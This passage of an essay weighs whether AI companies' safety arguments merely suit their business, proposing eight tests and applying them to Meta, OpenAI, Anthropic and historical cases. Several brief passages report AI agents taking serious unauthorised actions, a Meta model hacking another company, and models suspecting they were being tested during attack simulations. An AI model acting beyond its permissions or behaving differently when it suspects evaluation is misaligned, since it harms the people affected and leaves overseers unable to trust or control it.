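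The best-documented large case involved a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic noticed, banned the accounts and warned the victims. This shows that keeping weights private doesn't prevent misuse. But Anthropic could detect misuse that would have gone unseen if the attackers had run a model on their own computers, so we can't tell from known cases whether attackers use open or closed models more.

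Zuckerberg's essay is weaker on biology. He observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and says Meta should adjust its strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". By then, a company could not recall the weights it had already published and could change only later releases. His other proposals, to control dangerous materials and speed up the approval of treatments, make more sense because they would give defenders something like a patch, but they would need to be working before a model that made them necessary was released.

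### OpenAI closes, then opens

OpenAI began with an argument much like Zuckerberg's. When it launched in December 2015, its co-founder Elon Musk said the best defence against misuse of AI was to give as many people as possible access to it. The non-profit encouraged its researchers to publish and promised to share any patents.

In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI was founded, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, since sharing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe version. He added that sharing was the right strategy for recruitment for the time being. Musk agreed. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said publicly that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published.

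In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared misuse. It set up a profit-making arm later that year, then released the full model in November after seeing little sign of misuse. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through a paid service, saying this would bring in money and make misuse easier to stop. By 2023 it was keeping even GPT-4's size secret, and Sutskever told *The Verge* that competition was a more pressing reason for this than safety.

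Before OpenAI had anything to sell, it already had a safety argument for closing its models, which counts against the idea that it invented the argument to protect its revenue. But in 2016 the argument applied to AI that didn't exist yet, and OpenAI acted on it more firmly as secrecy became more profitable.

The order was different when OpenAI returned to open models with gpt-oss. The commercial reason to release it came before the evidence that it was safe enough. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open model that rivalled OpenAI's best. Within two weeks Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and in March he announced plans for one. In July OpenAI postponed the release for more safety tests, which could still have stopped it. After the release, Altman said that without gpt-oss, the world would mostly have built on Chinese open models.

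### Meta opens, closes and opens again

When Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that open models would be safer than the alternatives, Meta was giving away its Llama models and wasn't selling access to any of them. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, published in July 2025, he was more cautious about open release and gave safety as the reason. On a call with investors the day it was published, he also wondered whether releasing very large models mainly helped competitors.

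Meta had by then spent heavily on hiring for a new laboratory. Its first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 with closed weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, which had received a middling reception. Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow. *Life After Llama* reports that Muse Spark ranked fourth on one index of model intelligence. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, Meta then undercut its rivals on price with Muse Spark 1.1, helped by advertising revenue that companies dependent on AI sales don't have.

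On August 10, 2026, the day of Zuckerberg's essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change or sell it. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, points out that Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier. He interprets the move as a way to spread Meta's AI on hardware that Meta doesn't control. Fortune (2026) stresses competition with Chinese open models, which were getting close to the American frontier. In October, Meta published *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, about seven times as many as the larger gpt-oss model.

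The business explanation fits Meta's changes better than the safety one. Meta gave both kinds of reason on the same day in 2025, so we can't infer from their order which one drove its decision. But by August 2026, models had become much more capable and the signs of danger had increased. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, note that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's own models had hacked another company. If safety had driven Meta's caution in 2025, these events should have made it more cautious. Instead it became more open, at a time when open models could help it catch up with better-placed rivals.

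Zuckerberg could reply that he had always promised some open releases, and that the same events had made concentrated power look more dangerous. He also announced that Meta's independent directors will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and will review whether each release meets them, which is a real constraint. If Meta publishes the criteria, outsiders can see whether they change when its business does.

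## Tests for a convenient claim, tried on past cases

Outsiders cannot know how much safety, rather than competition, influenced Meta's decisions to close its models and then reopen them. They can still ask the same questions about every convenient claim, whoever makes it. Eight tests are useful for this, four about the claim itself and four about the speaker.

Lewis suggested three of the tests (direct search, belief change and order), and the strength test builds on his discussion of veganism. Separate measurement adapts the method of Ren and colleagues, and the test of other judges extends an argument by Alexander. The remaining two have no single source. The margin test is ordinary economic reasoning, and the test of costly exceptions treats a company's conduct the way courts treat admissions against interest.

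### Testing the claim

A reader can test a claim's *strength* by working out whether it means "also helps", "good on balance" or "best for both", and then which of these the speaker's decision requires. A company may be right that its models help safety research, but it needs a stronger claim to justify building the next one sooner. This test catches people who defend a modest claim but act on a bold one. It can mislead because modest claims are sometimes false, and one option is sometimes best for both goals, just as one runner sometimes wins both the 100 and the 200 metres.

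In a *direct search*, you set aside the option on offer and ask what you would choose if safety were the only goal. One of Lewis's readers, who had studied aid to poor countries, compared this to Jan Tinbergen's rule of economic policy that a government with several independent targets needs at least as many policies. Paying for a gas power station might be a good way to reduce poverty, while separate payments to protect Brazil's rainforest could prevent emissions for about $13 a ton. A single project chosen to do both might do less of each. But a direct search can also lead to an ideal that nobody will pay for, when only the profitable option will happen.

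The *margin* test compares the next dollar spent on capability with the next dollar spent on safety. Suppose a company's first $1 billion of capability work gives researchers a model worth studying and lowers the risk of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points. A second billion would lower it by only 0.1 points, while $1 billion of safety research would lower it by 0.5. After spending both billions on capability, the company could truthfully say that this work had reduced risk by more than a point per billion on average, about twice the figure for safety research. But the next billion should still go to safety. The test is limited because these numbers are usually guesses, and people who benefit from the claim can choose numbers that support it.

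*Separate measurement* means checking whether safety improves when capability is held fixed. Ren and colleagues found that some of the best base models, which lack the extra training chat models get, still scored higher than many chat models on MT-Bench, the test of preferred answers. Suppose that across many models, each extra point of capability goes with half a point of safety. If a new model is 16 points more capable and 10 points safer than the last one, capability accounts for 8 of those 10 points and something else for 2. This method can understate real progress. If every developer improved its safety training while its models were getting more capable, the calculation would attribute much of the resulting improvement to capability.

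### Testing the speaker

Lewis's test of *belief change* is based on people who become convinced that the distant future matters far more than they had thought, yet keep the same careers and charities and find new reasons for them. Applying it means listing the reasons someone gave for a conclusion, finding one that no longer holds, and checking whether the conclusion changed. OpenAI argued for starting early while computing power was scarce but later tried to make it abundant, so its argument does badly on this test.

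But some people look stubborn only because of their jobs. Another of Lewis's readers, who ran the charity Giving What We Can, said people often expected her to defend fighting poverty as the best cause, although she was deeply uncertain whether it was.

The test of *order* is whether the belief came before the interest. It can show that an interest didn't create a belief, but the old belief may be about a different question from the one at issue. Memory is also unreliable, so dated documents are better evidence than recollections. Oliver could insist that he became devoted to the opera only after an honest search for the best way to help people, and Eleanor would find that hard to disprove.

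The test of *other judges* is to check whether people who would gain nothing from the claim, or who would gain if it were false, agree with it. But disinterested people may know too little to be useful, and a whole profession can share a mistake.

A final test is to ask the speaker for cases where the two goals conflicted and safety won. Goals that are only weakly correlated must conflict sometimes, so someone who can't think of a single case probably hasn't looked. But companies choose which sacrifices to publicise, and a sacrifice may be smaller than it appears.

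### Checking your own judgement

People who apply these tests have their own biases, including a preference for whatever already exists. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the customers with a reliable supply preferred what they had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers who already had that service, 58.3% preferred to keep it.

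Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test for a debate about raising human intelligence by some medically safe method. Many people thought the consequences would be bad overall. The test is to ask them whether lowering intelligence would be good. If they say no, they must believe that the present level is better than the levels just above and below it. Few values of any quantity have that property, so anyone who believes this needs to explain why the present level does. If they can't, we have reason to suspect they favour it only because it is the present one.

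People can sometimes give a good reason for keeping things as they are. Bostrom and Ord accept that the human heart is probably about the right size for the body, because evolution would have removed worse proportions. They also accept that the disruption from a change can outweigh its benefits, which may be why the United States keeps its old units of measurement.

An AI company might say that spending a larger share of its budget on safety would make the world less safe, because it would fall behind careless rivals. The reversal test is to ask whether spending a *smaller* share would make the world safer. If not, the company should explain why its present share is right. It could reply that competition has pushed it towards the right share, much as evolution did with the heart. Bostrom and Ord answer the evolutionary argument by pointing out that evolution favours whatever helps animals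 reproduce, which may not be good for them. Competition similarly favours whatever share is most profitable, which may not be the safest.

Amodei passes this test on the pace of AI, since he thinks it should be slower. The test works best for small changes to something that comes in degrees, and is little help with a yes-or-no question such as whether Anthropic should exist.

Bostrom and Ord also propose a *double* reversal test. In their example, a poison gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain, and doctors offset the damage with a permanent treatment. Years later the poison starts to disappear, which will leave people cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this, so the treatment would apparently have been worth having even without the poison.

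An AI company could try the same exercise. Suppose its models become harder to test, so it builds new automated tests to catch as many faults as before. If it would keep running the new tests even after the models became easy to test again, it was probably catching too few faults to begin with. The parallel is imperfect because the company would already have paid to build the tests. Its wish to keep them shows that they are worth having, but not that they were worth the cost of building.

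Another technique is to imagine that the evidence had come out the other way. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, gave people with strong views on the death penalty research on whether it deters murder. In an earlier experiment, people on both sides had become more convinced of their own view, whichever evidence they read. This time the researchers told some people to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side.

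*How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) reports that people who tried to be fair were just as biased as before. Those who considered the opposite no longer gave higher ratings to studies they agreed with, and their views did not become more extreme. In a second experiment, on how people check their impressions of someone's personality, considering the opposite again worked better than trying to be fair.

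Later results are mixed. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, call the technique widely successful. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that using it to list reasons against a starting figure reduced that figure's influence on experts' estimates. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, the technique lowered inflated ratings of a supplier's costs but made no clear difference to ratings of its service. *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023), an experiment whose plan was published in advance, found little evidence that the technique reduced people's preference for agreeable information or their biased reading of evidence.

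The technique may not work reliably, but it takes almost no effort to try. Anyone who credits better training for the fall in attacks by Anthropic's later models should ask whether they would have trusted the same simulations if attacks had risen. People who dismiss the fall because the models suspected a test should likewise ask whether they would have mentioned those suspicions after a rise. Axt and To caution that a related technique, considering an alternative explanation, helped in one study only when people found the alternative believable. Someone who is certain that AI companies always lie may therefore gain little from imagining an honest one.

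### Four past cases

Each of these past claims suited at least some of the people who made it:

- *Airlines, 1978:* flying will stay safe if airlines can compete freely on fares and routes.
- *Leaded petrol, 1926:* the lead additive is good for motorists and harmless to the public.
- *Banks, 2005:* self-interest will keep banks careful, so they need only light supervision.
- *AES, 2000:* a public contest to break candidate ciphers will produce a secure standard, a method that also suited cryptographers who wanted to publish their work.

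In the table, "pass" means the answer available at the time would have made the claim more believable. In these older cases, the commercial or professional goal takes the place of capability.

| Test | Airlines, 1978 | Leaded petrol, 1926 | Banks, 2005 | AES, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Pass: "stay safe", not "safest" | Fail: "harmless" | Mixed: a bold claim, but only about protecting shareholders | Pass: a better chance of finding flaws |
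| Direct search | Fail: more inspections would come first | Fail: alcohol also stopped knocking | Fail: less borrowing would come first | Pass: open attack before anyone relied on the cipher |
| Margin | Unknown | Fail: experts wanted more research on harm | Unknown | Pass: rival teams did much of the testing |
| Separate measurement | Pass: accident records were separate from profits | Fail: seven months of study couldn't rule out slow poisoning | Fail: good economic results stood in for safety | Pass: experts attacked the designs directly |
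| Belief change | Unknown: the controls were still in place | Fail: workers' deaths did not change the claim | Fail: a hedge fund's near-collapse in 1998 changed little | Pass: NIST dropped weak designs |
| Order | Mixed: true of economists, less so of airlines | Fail: the claim arrived with the product | Pass: Greenspan had always defended free markets | Pass: the principle dated from 1883 |
| Other judges | Mixed: economists agreed, safety critics didn't | Mixed: a Yale physiologist warned, a government committee saw no reason for a ban | Pass: many regulators agreed | Pass: competitors tried to break each design |
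| Costly exceptions | Unknown | Fail: only a promise to stop if someone proved harm | Unknown | Pass: an American agency chose a Belgian design |

A cautious reader who applied these tests to airline deregulation would have worried too much. Nobody who cared only about safety would have started by deregulating fares, but the accident data showed no rise in risk afterwards. The claim was only that flying would *stay* safe, which could be true even if more inspections would have made it safer. Whether a direct search would have led to the same option matters much more when someone claims that option is the best.

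Anyone who relied on the tests of order and other judges would have been wrong about the banks. Greenspan's sincerity was good evidence that nobody had bought his opinion, but little evidence of how much Lehman Brothers could safely borrow. The test of other judges would also have been somewhat reassuring about leaded petrol.

Only the separate measurement test sorts all four cases correctly, passing airlines and AES and failing petrol and banks. This could be luck. If the eight tests were coin tosses, each would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four cases right, and there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did. The answers in the table also rely on hindsight. Someone who knows what lead did to children will easily call seven months of study too short, but a sympathetic observer in 1926 might have thought it long enough. Fitting known outcomes is therefore weak evidence for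 a test, and it would be fairer to judge the tests by claims whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks Anthropic lowers the total risk from AI by influencing its rivals and by publishing detailed reports that help the public oversee AI companies. This is a stronger claim than that the company also helps safety, but a weaker one than that a frontier company is the best possible way to improve it.

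The claim does worse in a direct search for alternatives, because it compares Anthropic with only one. A founder who cared only about safety could also have considered an organisation that tests other companies' models, a laboratory that publishes safety methods but sells nothing, or a company that deliberately stays just behind the leaders. Amodei's view that the race to the top works less powerfully from behind partly answers this. He would also have to show that leading brings enough extra influence to justify the extra hurry it causes.

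Outsiders can't apply the margin test to Anthropic. To pass it, the company would need to show that spending its next billion dollars on computing power will do more for safety, by preserving its influence, than spending the same amount on safety research. Anthropic is partly responsible for outsiders not knowing whether this is true, because it ended METR's study of how it divides its computing power.

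Separate measurement is almost as difficult, because it requires knowing how much rivals would have improved without Anthropic. OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators soon after Anthropic did, and Amodei points out that a White House accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry. But both came after the attack on Hugging Face, which gave everyone a new reason to act. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has reduced the risk, though METR has measured how much faster the company is improving its models.

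The result on belief change is mixed. Amodei changed his mind about pace when AI progress sped up, and asked for a slowdown. He did not change his mind about Anthropic's place at the front, writing that its theory "remains the same today". He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. That promise would be easier to test if the company said in advance what evidence would persuade it.

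The order of events is also mixed. Amodei feared superintelligence before he had a company, but he joined the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up medical research. So he already had a good reason to build AI when he concluded that building it carefully would also make it safer. That sequence defines suspicious convergence, even though his first motive was to cure diseases rather than make money.

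Others who share Amodei's fear disagree about the strategy. Mowshowitz rejects it, Lifland would rather pause, and Alexander accepts a version of it only as a fallback.

The claim does best on the test of whether Anthropic has ever acted against its commercial interest. Amodei says the company has given up revenue and "substantial chunks of our commercial lead", and the Pentagon dispute and the delay of Mythos are good examples. But Anthropic stayed at the frontier through both, and the theory depends on it staying there.

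Overall, the tests support the claim that Anthropic's example improves some of its rivals' practices, but they don't establish that this outweighs the speed Anthropic adds to the race. Outsiders could judge that better if they knew how Anthropic divides its computing power and had a dated list of the practices that rivals copied from it.

### The corporate plot

The opposite charge, that AI companies warn of catastrophe only to make money, is also convenient for many of the people who make it. If it is true, rivals, campaigners on other issues and people who dislike the industry can ignore the warnings. The tests work here if the two goals are to warn the public and to make a profit.

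Alexander describes people who call the warnings "a conspiracy to boost the companies' stocks". A weaker version of this charge is that the companies believe their warnings and also benefit from them. Much of the evidence for the weaker version, such as a company announcing a dangerous model shortly before selling a safer one, does little to show a conspiracy.

The direct search test counts against the conspiracy claim. A company that wanted only profit would probably advertise its product as both powerful and safe, while lobbying quietly for rules that suited it. It would be unlikely to choose warnings of extinction, and Anthropic softened its own warnings when it had shares to sell. On the margin, nobody seems to have measured whether one more warning brings in more money than the same effort spent on sales. Warnings can certainly be expensive if governments act on them, as when the American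 order in June made Anthropic switch off its best models.

Separate measurement means looking for the danger directly instead of relying on what the companies say. METR, investigating the July attack, and the UK AI Security Institute, replaying its own incident, both found AI agents taking serious unauthorised actions. This makes it hard to argue that the companies invented the problem, though they could still exploit it.

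These findings also gave anyone who thought in 2025 that rogue AI agents were a marketing story good reason to reconsider after July 2026, yet Alexander was still answering the charge in October. He also has strong evidence that the worry came first, since Amodei and Altman were worried before they had companies to promote. The same test should apply to the accusers. Aidan Gomez of Cohere already had a competing business when he called long-term risks a possible distraction, while Karpf has no AI company to protect.

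Many people outside the companies share their fears. After leaving Google, Geoffrey Hinton put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, later said there would be about a 50% chance of doom soon after AI reached human level. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. These estimates differ too much to be treated as measurements, but none of the three men was promoting an AI company when he gave his.

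An accuser should be able to name an exception, meaning a warning that helped a company but was still justified. Thompson can, since he thinks Anthropic's caution about Mythos may have been right, and Karpf accepts that the warnings are sincere. Neither alleges a plot, which makes their criticisms more persuasive.

The conspiracy charge therefore does badly on nearly every test, while the weaker version does well. Outsiders should accept that the concern is real but still read the details of each proposed rule.

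### Misusing the tests

The easiest way to misuse the tests is to apply them only to opponents. Almost everyone has a possible source of bias, so people accused of bias can usually accuse their critics in return. In Lewis's example, Eleanor says Oliver is biased by his history with the opera, and Oliver replies that her own idea of the good is too narrow. One remedy is to settle the standard before looking at who made the claim. Axt and To describe a hiring experiment in which people who committed to their criteria in advance showed no gender bias. A reader could likewise decide what would count as an exception that goes against the claimant's own interests before asking whether Anthropic or one of its critics has made one.

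Another misuse is to treat a failed test as a refutation. If a speaker has an interest in the conclusion, has never changed their mind and can't name an exception, their word deserves little weight, but their argument may still be sound. Even if a claim fails the direct search test, that shows only that a better option may exist, and the proposed option could still do a lot of good. Counting passes and failures is also a mistake, because one good measurement can matter more than all four facts about the speaker.

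Lewis advises Eleanor to keep talking to Oliver, because she may be wrong about his bias, and even a biased enthusiast can tell her things she doesn't know. He also suggests that she watch for the same mistake in herself. He admits that he had used such suspicious arguments to defend donating to fight global poverty, and he was fairly confident that his decision to stay in medicine wasn't really based on the merits either.
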